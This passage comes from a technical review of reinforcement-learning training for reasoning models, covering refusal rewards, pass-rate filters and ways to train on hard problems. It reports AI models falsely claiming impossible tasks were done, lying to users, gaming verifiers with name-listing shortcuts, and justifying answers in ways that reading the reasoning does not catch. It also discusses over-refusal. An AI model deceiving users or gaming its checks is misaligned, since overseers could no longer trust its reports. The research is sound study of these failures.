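| None | 59.7 / 65.5 | 46.9 / 89.4 | 63.3 / 78.6 | 50.8 / 80.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.1 / 99.0 | 43.3 / 85.0 | 56.4 / 95.0 | 43.6 / 83.0 |
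| Three-valued reward | 62.7 / 99.0 | 44.6 / 86.0 | 68.2 / 23.0 | 48.4 / 79.0 |
| Supervised training with refusals | 59.1 / 17.0 | 0.0 / 5.0 | 63.1 / 15.0 | 0.0 / 10.0 |
| CaRL | 61.0 / 7.0 | 46.3 / 43.0 | 67.3 / 1.0 | 44.9 / 36.0 |

The three-valued reward alone didn't help the 8B model on Countdown. Guan and colleagues argue that models produce too few refusals for the reward to reinforce, and they report an initial refusal rate of 0%. In their main results, however, the untrained 8B model refuses about 14% of the time on Countdown. At that rate, 91% of groups of 16 would contain at least one refusal if refusals were spread evenly over the puzzles. They may have been concentrated on a few, or training may have discouraged them because most of the model's attempts succeeded. The added refusals made a large difference for the 8B model and a smaller one for the 14B model, which had already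 learned to refuse from the reward alone.

CaRL avoided the worst over-refusal. Supervised training with refusals made both models refuse more than 90% of Sudoku puzzles and solve none, while models trained with CaRL kept most of their accuracy. But the 14B model lost 5.9 points on Sudoku. On AIME 2024 and GPQA, a science test, the 8B model lost 0.8 and 1.5 points, and its responses became 16% and 25% shorter. Guan and colleagues don't report how many of the refused problems the trained models could have solved. They measured this only for a Qwen3-32B they hadn't trained, using a prompt that encouraged it to admit failure. On the hardest Countdown puzzles, it refused about 10% of those it could usually solve and attempted about 70% of those it usually couldn't.

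These puzzles have solutions, unlike SUM questions, so rewarding refusal on them can conflict with persistence. At a pass rate of 0.3, attempting a puzzle earns −0.4 on average and refusing earns 0, so the reward favors giving up. Refusing may be right for a user who can't check the answer, but a user with a reliable checker would probably prefer ten attempts. Refusing early also prevents the model from practicing on problems it could have learned to solve.

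Other methods teach refusal on questions with missing information, where this conflict doesn't arise. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a supervised stage before GRPO in which the model learns to state whether a question is answerable before solving it. This gives GRPO some refusals to reinforce. During GRPO, refusing an answerable question gets −1 and a wrong answer gets 0, which discourages over-refusal but makes guessing safer than refusing when the model is unsure. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward of 0.3 for refusing an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing, so a blanket "I don't know" gets only part of the reward.

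Teaching refusal can also reduce wasted reasoning. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that reasoning models write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while people put similar effort into both. They trained several models with a GRPO reward for efficiently checking whether a task contains all the necessary information. This improved abstention performance by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

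### Training on infeasible tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI describes a similar approach in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. It gave the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were programming tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. Others required tools that OpenAI had disabled, or referred to an image or other input that it had removed.

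Rewarding honest admissions gives the model a way to succeed on tasks that would otherwise have a pass rate of zero.

OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, o3, and counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by saying that an impossible task was finished.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, programming | 47% | 17% |
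| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The largest improvements are on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, the model still failed to abstain on nearly half. The two models also differ in many ways besides this training, and OpenAI gives no results for a version of GPT-5 without it, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding honest admissions.

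In March 2026, OpenAI was still using deception tests from the GPT-5 system card to evaluate GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the later GPT-5.6 Sol took unwanted actions, and sometimes lied to users, far more often than GPT-5.5 did, which OpenAI attributes partly to "overeagerness to complete the task".

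## Guesses and shortcuts on problems that are rarely solved

A filter that requires at least one success keeps a nearly impossible problem only if the verifier accepted one of the model's answers. That answer may come from sound reasoning, a lucky guess, or a flawed argument that ends on the right number, or it may be a wrong answer that matches a faulty answer key. However the model reached it, GRPO gives a lone success in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible for a group of that size.

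### How often a success is a guess

Suppose a model solves a problem by sound reasoning in 1% of attempts and by a lucky guess in 3%. Its pass rate is 4%, and three out of four successes are guesses. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, give a general formula. If sound reasoning succeeds with probability α, and any other attempt passes the verifier with probability ε, then

unsound share of successes = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

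The table keeps ε at 3% while sound reasoning improves.

| Sound solutions | Pass rate | Unsound share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 75% |
| 3% | 6% | 49% |
| 10% | 13% | 21% |
| 30% | 32% | 7% |

Guesses therefore matter much less once the model can sometimes solve a problem without guessing. The formula uses the same ε for every problem, but guessing is easier on multiple-choice questions and on problems whose answer is a small whole number.

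Dynamic sampling doesn't raise the share of successes that come from unsound reasoning on a hard problem, because the all-wrong groups it discards contain no successes. But if a filter applied before training keeps every problem with at least one success, a problem can pass by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. If the model can only guess the answer, with a 3% chance of being right each time, the chance of at least one success is 22% in eight attempts and 86% in 64.

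Even if most successes are guesses, training doesn't necessarily make guessing more common. As in the two-strategy example, the average update favors whichever strategy succeeds more often per attempt. Suppose the model guesses in 90% of attempts with a success rate of 3.3%, and works carefully in the other 10% with a success rate of 10%. Guesses supply three-quarters of the successes, but the average update favors careful work. The danger grows if the model trains on the same problem many times, because the correct answer stays the same and the model can memorize it.

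Rare successes also have limited influence overall. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper limit on GRPO's expected correctness signal that shrinks in proportion to the pass rate. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) adds that the signal is noisy when successes are rare, because the rewarded part of an update often comes from a single rollout. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reduces the weight of such rollouts by not dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. In groups of eight rollouts, a lone success then counts 1.75 times as much as each success in a group with four successes, instead of 2.65 times.

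### Checking the reasoning behind rare successes

Rao and colleagues measured how often an accepted answer was unsound. They sampled up to eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three people with doctorates in mathematics checked 100 accepted answers from each category, without knowing which category each was from. Two language models judged larger samples.

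| Attempts needed | Unsound, human graders | Unsound, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Unsound, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3 to 4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 to 8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

With 100 answers per category, chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 28% to 49%. The first row is also high, so unsound successes aren't confined to the hardest problems.

It is less clear how much harm these guesses and shortcuts do. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with 0, then trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With 16 attempts per problem, the model matched the false reference in 28% of cases, and with two attempts it did so in 4%. Yet after four rounds of training, accuracy was higher with 16 attempts (19.1%) than with two (12.7%). Sixteen attempts also yielded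 about four times as many training pairs, which may have outweighed the added errors.

*FAPO* (2025) reports that 20% to 40% of correct rollouts from several models contained flawed reasoning, and that the share stayed near 30% as accuracy rose in a simulated training run. Rao and colleagues' formula instead predicts a steep fall for a fixed ε. The share may have held steady because a better model also gets the right answer more often when its reasoning is flawed. Performance improved when the researchers penalized flawed solutions that Qwen3-32B detected, so rewarding such solutions does seem to hurt performance.

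Many rare successes may have little effect. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models using GRPO with dynamic sampling and examined the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of these problems produced correct rollouts during training but still had pass rates below 10% at the end, in each of three separate runs. Ensuring that every group had exactly one correct and seven incorrect rollouts didn't help, and neither did using groups of 64 rollouts.

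GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning in correct answers to these problems lower than in correct answers to hard problems the models did learn. One model, asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region, described the region as a flat square with an area of 256, multiplied by 1/8 for no valid reason, and got the right answer, 32. A method like this is unlikely to work on other problems. Chen and colleagues also found that during longer training, the reward on some unlearned problems rose sharply while accuracy on separate validation problems fell, which is consistent with the model memorizing answers.

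### Training on easy, medium and hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests the effect of difficulty by training models on different parts of MATH with GRPO. The researchers sorted the problems by the initial model's results in eight attempts at each one. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
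|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy: solved in all 8 attempts | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium: solved at least once in 2 attempts | 34.3 | 44.4 | 19.4 |
| Medium: solved at least once in 4 attempts | 34.9 | 44.7 | 19.7 |
| Medium: solved at least once in 8 attempts | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard: never solved in 8 attempts | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |

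The paper is inconsistent about whether the medium sets include problems the model always solved. The largest medium set gave the best result of any training set for all three models, but it beat the full set by at most 1 point. Training on hard problems alone left every model within 2 points of its starting score. These averages suggest that models learn little from hard problems, but are only weak evidence that including them does harm.

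The single-problem runs show more variation. The researchers chose ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems, and trained a separate copy of the 1.5B model on each. The averages below are calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Difficulty of the one training problem | Average score | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.1 | n/a | n/a |
| Easy | 35.1 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
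| Medium | 35.5 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Hard | 32.6 | 26.0 | 39.8 |

All 20 runs on easy and medium problems beat the initial model. Part of that gain probably came from learning how to present answers. Scores on one test, Minerva, rose from 16% to at least 22% in every run that earned rewards, including runs trained on hard problems. In the three runs that earned none, scores rose only to between 17% and 18%.

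Those three runs used hard problems the model never learned to solve, and their average scores stayed close to the initial model's. The best hard run began with a reward of 0.43, so the model was already solving its problem fairly often. In the other six hard runs, the model went from almost no success on its training problem to at least 98%. Their scores on the five tests averaged 31.8, barely above the initial model's, and ranged from 26.0 to 35.5. Learning to pass a rarely solved problem therefore helped little on average and sometimes clearly lowered test scores.

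### The answer-only shortcut

One harmful problem asked for an angle in a geometric figure with two parallel lines. The model wrote the correct answer, 40, without showing any work, and the verifier rewarded the response. Over 58 updates, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, mostly within the first 20. Accuracy fell from 40% to 25% on AMC, from 65% to 48% on MATH-500 and from 31% to 22% on OlympiadBench. Responses got shorter before accuracy fell, so developers could use a sudden drop in length as an early sign of this failure.

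A run with only one problem exaggerates the danger, because if the answer is always 40, giving it immediately always works. With thousands of different problems, answering immediately would fail on most of them, and GRPO would penalize it whenever longer attempts did better.

Other harmful problems were themselves flawed. In one, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days, and the task is to find the total cost. The correct answer is $574, but the reference answer was 41, the cost for a single day. A verifier would reject every correct solution and reward one that omitted the multiplication by 14. Such a problem would have a low pass rate, as a hard problem does, and a single rollout with this mistake is enough for a pass-rate filter to keep it in the training set.

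### What the internal features can show

The researchers also looked for changes inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set. Researchers label each feature by the text on which it is most active. The team used a temporal sparse autoencoder, which also encourages some features to stay stable across neighboring words. They trained it on one layer of the model that had learned from all of MATH, then applied it unchanged to the other models.

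It scored features by how much more active they were on words associated with reasoning than on other words. The single-problem runs strengthened different features at each level:

- Easy problems strengthened a feature that responds to the equals sign when a calculation reaches its result, and another that responds to "There" in statements such as "There are 9 such numbers".
- Medium problems strengthened a feature for phrases in which the model narrates its solution, in addition to the one for algebraic steps such as substituting.
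- Hard problems strengthened features for connecting words such as "therefore" and "so", and for the word "is". The paper calls this connective filler, because such words are common in long explanations whether or not the reasoning is valid.

The filler finding fits the idea that rewarding rare successes reinforces text that only looks like reasoning. But the researchers interpret similar evidence differently elsewhere in the paper. Training on the whole hard set strengthened 35 features that training on the easy or medium set did not. They interpret some of these, linked to words such as "implies", "conclude" and "assume", as signs of advanced proof-style reasoning, and dismiss most of the rest as probable statistical artifacts. It is hard to see why "therefore" should indicate filler while "implies" indicates genuine deduction.

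*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason for caution. The researchers selected features that were much more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features responded when a few associated words were inserted into text without reasoning. The researchers tested 248 of the remaining features with counterexamples written by a language model, and none met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

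Their criteria were strict, and they studied other models and ordinary sparse autoencoders. Still, a method that scores features by reasoning-related words is especially likely to find features that detect those words. The labels can show that a model's activity around "therefore" changed during training, but not whether the argument before it was valid or whether the feature made the model reason better or worse.

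### Shortcuts that always pass

Some shortcuts don't depend on luck. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. A proper rule might be that eastbound trains carry a red car. A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name, which labels every train correctly without explaining how the two groups differ.

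To detect this, Helff and colleagues checked each answer on the original trains and again on identical trains with new names. A real rule passes both checks, while a list of names passes only the first. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks solved with a real rule, followed by the number of shortcuts in 250 tasks.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 0 | 77 / 3 | 50 / 1 |
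| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 85 / 0 | 26 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 98 / 0 | 50 / 14 | 23 / 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 100 / 1 | 74 / 23 | 44 / 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 74 / 37 | 12 / 147 | 3 / 184 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 68 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 60 / 1 | 11 / 3 | 2 / 7 |

About 96% of the GPT-5 nano answers that passed the first check on the hard tasks were shortcuts, compared with 17% on the easy ones. The same selection effect occurs with lucky guesses, because unsound answers make up a larger share of what a weak check accepts when sound answers are rare. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more real solutions and more shortcuts.

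Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that they believe were trained without reinforcement learning with verifiers. But this training doesn't always lead to shortcuts, since the two OLMo 3 models they tested had it and also produced none. OLMo 3.1, which had more of this training, produced 13 shortcuts.

Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7B OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with a weaker verifier that checked only the original trains and one with a stronger verifier that checked the renamed trains. With the weaker verifier, rewards under the two checks separated after about 250 steps, and the gap grew to roughly 3.5 points out of 10. With the stronger verifier, the gap stayed near zero. They ran each condition only once, but the size and timing of the gap strongly suggest that the weaker verifier caused the shortcuts.

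A minimum pass rate wouldn't prevent this. Once the model has learned to list the names, its pass rates on hard tasks rise into the range that a band filter keeps. An upper limit might eventually remove these tasks, but only after training has rewarded the shortcut.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose shortcuts either. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3B model on mathematics problems in which the question number was secretly the answer. The model learned to commit to an answer early and then write a plausible justification. GPT-4o, reading the written reasoning, detected these cases with an F1 score of 0.62, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. A method that tracked the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.90.

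### Raising the minimum pass rate

Requiring more successes removes many problems whose answers the model can only guess. The table shows the chance that a filter keeps a problem after eight attempts, for different minimum numbers of successes.

| Problem | At least 1 success | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses only, 3% right | 22% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Guesses only, four answer choices | 90% | 63% | 32% |
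| Sound solutions, 10% right | 57% | 19% | 4% |
| Sound solutions, 30% right | 94% | 74% | 45% |

Requiring two successes removes about nine-tenths of the problems that the model rarely guesses correctly and that a one-success rule would keep. It also removes two-thirds of the problems that the model solves with sound reasoning 10% of the time. Multiple-choice questions often pass even a three-success minimum, so developers would do better to ask for a written answer.

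The experiments on MATH suggest that the hard problems that filtering removes matter. With two attempts per problem, the medium set contains only problems the model solved at least once, which excludes more hard problems than the same rule with eight attempts. Using eight attempts instead of two raised the average score by 1.9 to 3.8 points across the three models. The larger set may have helped because it was more varied, but its additional hard problems caused no visible harm.

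Pass rates also can't separate useful hard problems from useless ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model improved during training on roughly half of the initially hard problems that produced correct rollouts, but not on the rest. A filter with a minimum pass rate of 10% would tend to remove both groups. Pikus and colleagues found that the hardest tenth of GSM8K gave the largest gains, which is another reason not to discard hard problems by default.

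*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) shows that much of GRPO's benefit can come from hard problems. Hard test problems accounted for 85% of the improvement over the initial model after training on problems of mixed difficulty, and 56% after training on easy problems. The initial model could already solve 98% of a sample of test problems within 64 attempts, so GRPO mostly made occasional successes reliable. A high minimum pass rate would remove many problems on which the model could make this progress.

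Bae and colleagues got their best average with a minimum pass rate of 0.3. They didn't check the reasoning behind correct answers, so it is unclear whether fewer lucky successes contributed to the gain.

A developer could instead keep a low minimum pass rate but count only successes whose reasoning passes a second check. This would target guesses without removing every hard problem, but it depends on a good judge. On the problems that took Rao and colleagues' model five to eight attempts, human graders rejected 49% of accepted answers, while the better of the two language-model judges rejected 24%.

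## Ways to train on the problems a filter would discard

Developers can try to create a training signal from problems they would otherwise drop or set aside in an easy pool. The methods change where the model starts, how the program computes advantages, whether a group contains a success, or what the model learns from. Each change also affects which behavior training rewards.

### Starting partway through an attempt

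A nearly solved problem becomes harder if the model has to continue from a mistake. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, used this to get a signal from problems the model almost always solves:

1. The model attempts each problem 128 times. The program selects the problems with 121 to 127 correct attempts and takes one failed attempt at each.
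2. The program cuts the failed attempt at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and the model continues from each cut 32 times.
3. The program keeps the opening part, or prefix, from which the model succeeds closest to half the time.
4. The problem and this prefix together become the new prompt for a variant of GRPO, so the update affects only what the model writes after the mistake.

If a problem has a pass rate of 95%, a group of eight rollouts contains 0.4 failures on average, and the chance of a mixed group is 0.34 (1 − 0.95⁸ − 0.05⁸). If the pass rate falls to 50% after a failure prefix, the group contains four failures on average, and the chance of a mixed group rises to 0.99 (1 − 2 × 0.5⁸). The average standard deviation of the rewards rises from 0.12 to 0.46. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the average update becomes about four times as large if correct and incorrect rollouts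 differ equally in direction.

A rollout that builds on the mistake in the prefix usually fails and gets a negative advantage, while one that corrects the mistake gets a positive advantage. Training should therefore make the model better at recovering from errors.

Kim and colleagues trained the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on different parts of MATH's 7,500 training problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

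| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 40.6% |
| All of MATH | 40.9% |
| Solved at most 120 times in 128 | 41.7% |
| Solved 121 to 127 times, from the beginning | 40.7% |
| Solved 121 to 127 times, from failure prefixes | 44.5% |
| Failure prefixes plus problems solved at most 120 times | 42.3% |
| New problems with pass rates near 50% | 44.0% |

A filter with an upper limit on pass rate would discard the problems in the fifth row, which gave a larger gain than the problems it would keep in the third row. Training on the new problems worked about as well as training on the failure prefixes, and reached 44.4% with a higher token limit. Failure prefixes can therefore replace newly collected problems, but aren't clearly better. It is unclear why adding problems that were solved less often reduced the gain.

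The method can't use the 2,455 problems that the model solved in all 128 attempts, because they have no failed attempts to start from. Finding failures and choosing prefixes also takes a lot of computation. Cutting every failed attempt in half instead of testing different lengths still gave 44.3%.

Kim and colleagues also tested recovery directly by having each model continue from the first 30% of one of its own failed attempts at each of 131 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points for the model trained on failure prefixes, 12.0 points for the initial model and 16.9 points for the model trained on new problems. The comparison between the two trained models is the most informative because their overall accuracy was similar. However, each model started from its own mistakes, and some models' mistakes may have been easier to correct.

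When given the first 30% of a correct attempt, the model trained on failure prefixes solved only 65.5% of the problems, compared with 70.3% for the initial model. Training seems to have made it more willing to abandon its earlier reasoning, even when that reasoning was right.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, use prefixes during training to make hard problems easier and easy problems harder. Their method, Prefix Sampling, uses groups of eight rollouts. If one or two succeed, a new group starts partway through a successful attempt. If six or seven succeed, the new group starts partway through a failed one. The program adjusts the prefix lengths to keep the average pass rate of the new groups near 50%. For software tasks, it reruns the saved actions to restore the code and tool outputs before the model continues.

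Prefix Sampling still discards groups with no successes or no failures. It therefore helps with problems that a narrow band filter would remove, but not with groups that dynamic sampling discards.

The main benefit of Prefix Sampling is speed. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Qwen3-14B trained with it matched the best score of an ordinary run in 66 hours instead of 133, and later peaked at 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary run. Qwen3-32B needed 173 hours instead of 268, but its best score was no higher. The best scores on AIME 2025 were also nearly the same with and without the method.

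In a test with a 4B model, training converged after 211 updates without prefixes, 186 with only successful prefixes, and 110 with both successful and failed prefixes. Giving the model a head start on hard problems therefore explains only a small part of the speedup. Pass rates also varied widely between prefixes, which the average doesn't show. About 27% of the restarted groups were all successes or all failures, whereas fewer than 1% would be if every prefix gave a 50% chance of success.

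When the model continues from a successful prefix, it is rewarded for finishing from a good position but gets no practice reaching one, whereas continuing from a failed prefix rewards recovery. In one example, the problem was to find how many of 50 students could score above the class average. The correct answer is 49, but the prefix included the false rule that no more than half could. Four of the eight continuations still reached 49, and one explicitly rejected the rule. A model could learn self-correction from such continuations, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained models corrected themselves more often.

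### Giving uniform groups an advantage

For uniform groups, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, replace the group's average reward with an estimate that can never be exactly 0 or 1. Their method, AERO, starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, the estimate is

estimated pass rate = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

After eight failures, the estimated pass rate is 0.1, so each reward is 0.1 below the baseline. After eight successes, the estimate is 0.9, so each reward is 0.1 above it. The group's own standard deviation is still zero, but the estimate implies a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. Dividing by 0.3 would give each of the eight failures an advantage of −0.33.

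This penalty helps only if the model can sometimes solve the problem. If it can't, every possible rollout gets the same advantage A, and the average update is

A × E[∇ log π(rollout)] = 0

because the probabilities of all possible rollouts must add up to 1. The penalty then adds noise without a consistent direction. If the model can sometimes succeed, the penalty falls only on the incorrect rollouts, so on average it raises the pass rate. The same reasoning applies to groups in which every rollout is correct.

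AERO's loss also divides by the length of each rollout, which breaks this balance. The average update favors longer answers on problems the model never solves, because a longer answer gets a smaller penalty per token, and shorter answers on problems it always solves. AERO could therefore encourage a model to keep writing when it has no chance of success. This follows from the formula, but Zhang and colleagues don't report answer length, so their results don't test it.

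AERO also changes how many rollouts the program generates and keeps. It starts with eight per problem. If all eight fail, it generates two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. For problems with a success rate below 50%, it keeps every success and an equal number of failures.

When training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AERO used half as much computation as GRPO and cut the time per update from 34.3 to 19.1 minutes. Its average accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 34.0% for GRPO and 34.1% for DAPO, but differences this small could be due to chance. Adding only the new estimate to GRPO raised accuracy from 31.8% to 32.2%. AERO's main benefit is therefore that it saves time and computation, mostly by training on fewer rollouts.

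Searching until the first success can also bring in unsound answers like those Rao and colleagues found. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes another search method, which adjusts how randomly the model chooses words on prompts that no longer give a signal. It reports higher average and majority-vote accuracy on mathematics tests.

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, to get a training signal from groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. Every token gets a positive advantage in an all-correct group and a negative one in an all-wrong group. Where the model was more uncertain, the positive advantage is larger and the penalty is smaller. This probably reinforces choices between different ways forward in correct solutions and protects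 some exploration in failed ones.

But a model's uncertainty about a token doesn't show whether that token helped. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) points out that some methods reward high-entropy tokens in correct answers while others favor low-entropy ones. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a separate test of Le and colleagues' method on two small Qwen3.5 models. Adding it to GRPO raised average scores on text, image and video tasks by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is weak evidence of a benefit.

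### Supplying a missing success

Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, turn failed attempts into successful ones:

1. The program takes a failed rollout and treats its first 80% as a prefix.
2. It adjusts the prefix's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The changes make the reference answer more likely and the original failed ending less likely.
3. The model writes a new ending from the adjusted prefix, and the verifier checks the answer.
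4. If the answer is correct, the program converts the prefix back into ordinary tokens and adds the complete attempt to the group.

Each adjusted embedding must remain a weighted average of real token embeddings, which makes it harder to hide the answer in meaningless numbers.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on problems that each model had failed in all 32 initial attempts. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 6,580 such problems, and the method found at least one success on about 40% of them. The table shows results on four mathematics tests after training on only these problems.

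| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 46.7% | n/a |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 14.7% | 44.8% | 5.8 hours |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 17.7% | 50.7% | 9.6 hours |
| GRPO with LatentRevise | 18.1% | 53.5% | 7.2 hours |

The method clearly beat GRPO with the same group size. It also beat GRPO with 16 rollouts, by a small margin with one attempt and a larger one with 32, while taking less time. For Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@32 rose by less than one point over the untrained model, so the large gain in coverage may not carry over to stronger models.

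Guo and colleagues found that the new endings in the recovered examples were longer than the originals and often contained phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider". With the published settings, at least 66% of each original embedding remains after the adjustments, so most tokens in the prefix probably convert back to what the model first wrote. A recovered example may therefore consist of a mistaken start followed by a correction, in which case training on it would reward the model for recovering from mistakes. But they didn't measure whether the trained model corrected itself more often.

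The method uses the reference answer to steer the model, but the verifier still checks only the final answer, so the model could learn to justify a known answer with reasoning that doesn't support it.

Hints are a more direct way to produce successes. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* describes putting a teacher's help in the prompt when every rollout fails. Kim and colleagues describe two other methods, BREAD and POPE, that give the model part of a correct solution and produce gains that carry over to problems without hints. As with successful prefixes, the model gets more practice completing a solution than finding its first steps.

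SCOPE-RL, the method of Liu and colleagues, instead breaks a problem into sub-questions. It creates them before training, in a series that leads to the original problem. If fewer than half of the model's eight ordinary rollouts succeed, the model tries again, this time seeing the sub-questions but not their answers. Half of the reward is for answering the sub-questions in order, and half is for the final answer, which counts only if every sub-question is also answered correctly.

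With two sub-questions, a rollout earns 0.25 for solving the first, 0.5 for solving both, and 1 for also solving the main problem. Suppose all eight rollouts get the final answer wrong, but five solve neither sub-question, two solve only the first, and one solves both. Their GRPO advantages are −0.71, +0.71 and +2.12 respectively, so training rewards partial progress, whereas scoring only the final answer would give all eight the same reward. A rollout that gets the first sub-question wrong earns nothing, even if its final answer happens to be correct.

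Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on 2,400 problems from DAPO's dataset. Average accuracy was 65.9% with sub-questions and 55.8% with ordinary GRPO. Answers averaged about 6,900 tokens with both methods, but sub-questions raised the share of steps that a language-model judge rated useful from 56.8% to 60.7%. With problems from Big-Math, sub-questions also raised accuracy and made answers 24% shorter.

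The method also uses sub-questions on problems with one to three successes in eight attempts, so part of the gain comes from problems a filter would keep. It generates a second group of rollouts for each hard problem as well. Still, the results suggest that rewarding intermediate progress can improve accuracy without making answers longer.

### Learning without differences in reward

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information, such as the correct answer. The copy assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. This can provide a training signal even if every rollout gets the same reward.

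Plain self-distillation can also hurt performance. When Guo and colleagues used it on the problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had never solved, average pass@1 fell from 16.1% to 7.1%. The copy of the model that acted as teacher had been given the answer, but its predictions didn't reliably help the model once it had made a mistake.

*CAST* (2026) describes a version that keeps GRPO's usual advantages for groups with both correct and incorrect answers, and assigns fixed advantages to groups where the answers are all correct or all incorrect. It then adjusts each token's advantage using the difference between the copy's probability for that token and the model's. The model can therefore learn from a solved problem without first finding a failed attempt.

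Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, use self-distillation to teach a model what to expect before it starts. Their method, SRD, has these steps:

1. The model attempts the task, and the verifier scores the result.
2. Without seeing the attempt, the model predicts what knowledge the task requires or what mistakes it might make.
3. A copy of the model sees the attempt and the correct answer, and assigns its own probabilities to the tokens of that prediction.
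4. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, alongside the usual GRPO update.

The lessons cover useful knowledge from successful attempts and mistakes from failed ones. The method probably rewards planning and predicting difficulties, although the model doesn't have to write out these predictions when people use it.

For Qwen3.5-9B, adding SRD to GRPO raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 55.1% to 64.6%. In a separate programming experiment without dynamic sampling, 98% of a 2B model's groups contained only failures. GRPO alone finished with a 0% success rate on its training tasks, while GRPO with SRD reached 60.6%. Much of the difference may come from the copy's access to correct answers, which GRPO used only to calculate rewards.

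These results provide little evidence about always-solved problems, because the 9B mathematics result used only lessons from failures. In further tests, lessons from successes had mixed effects. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, adding them to GRPO with SRD raised a 4B model's success rate from 71.0% to 75.4%, but adding them to a different training method with SRD lowered it from 68.5% to 55.9%. Models can therefore learn from always-solved groups, but doing so doesn't reliably improve their performance.

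Zhang and colleagues also compared the words models used on programming tasks. With SRD, the model used more connecting words and explicit planning language, and less mathematical notation. The average response grew by less than one token. This suggests the model's writing style changed, but it doesn't establish that the model planned better or recovered from more mistakes.

### Which studies measured behavior

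Only Kim and colleagues tested whether a trained model recovered better from a wrong start. Some of the other studies measured other behavior, and the rest measured only accuracy and resource use.

| Method | Study | Behavior measured |
|---|---|---|
| Failure-prefix conditioning | Kim and colleagues | Recovery from mistakes and use of correct starts |
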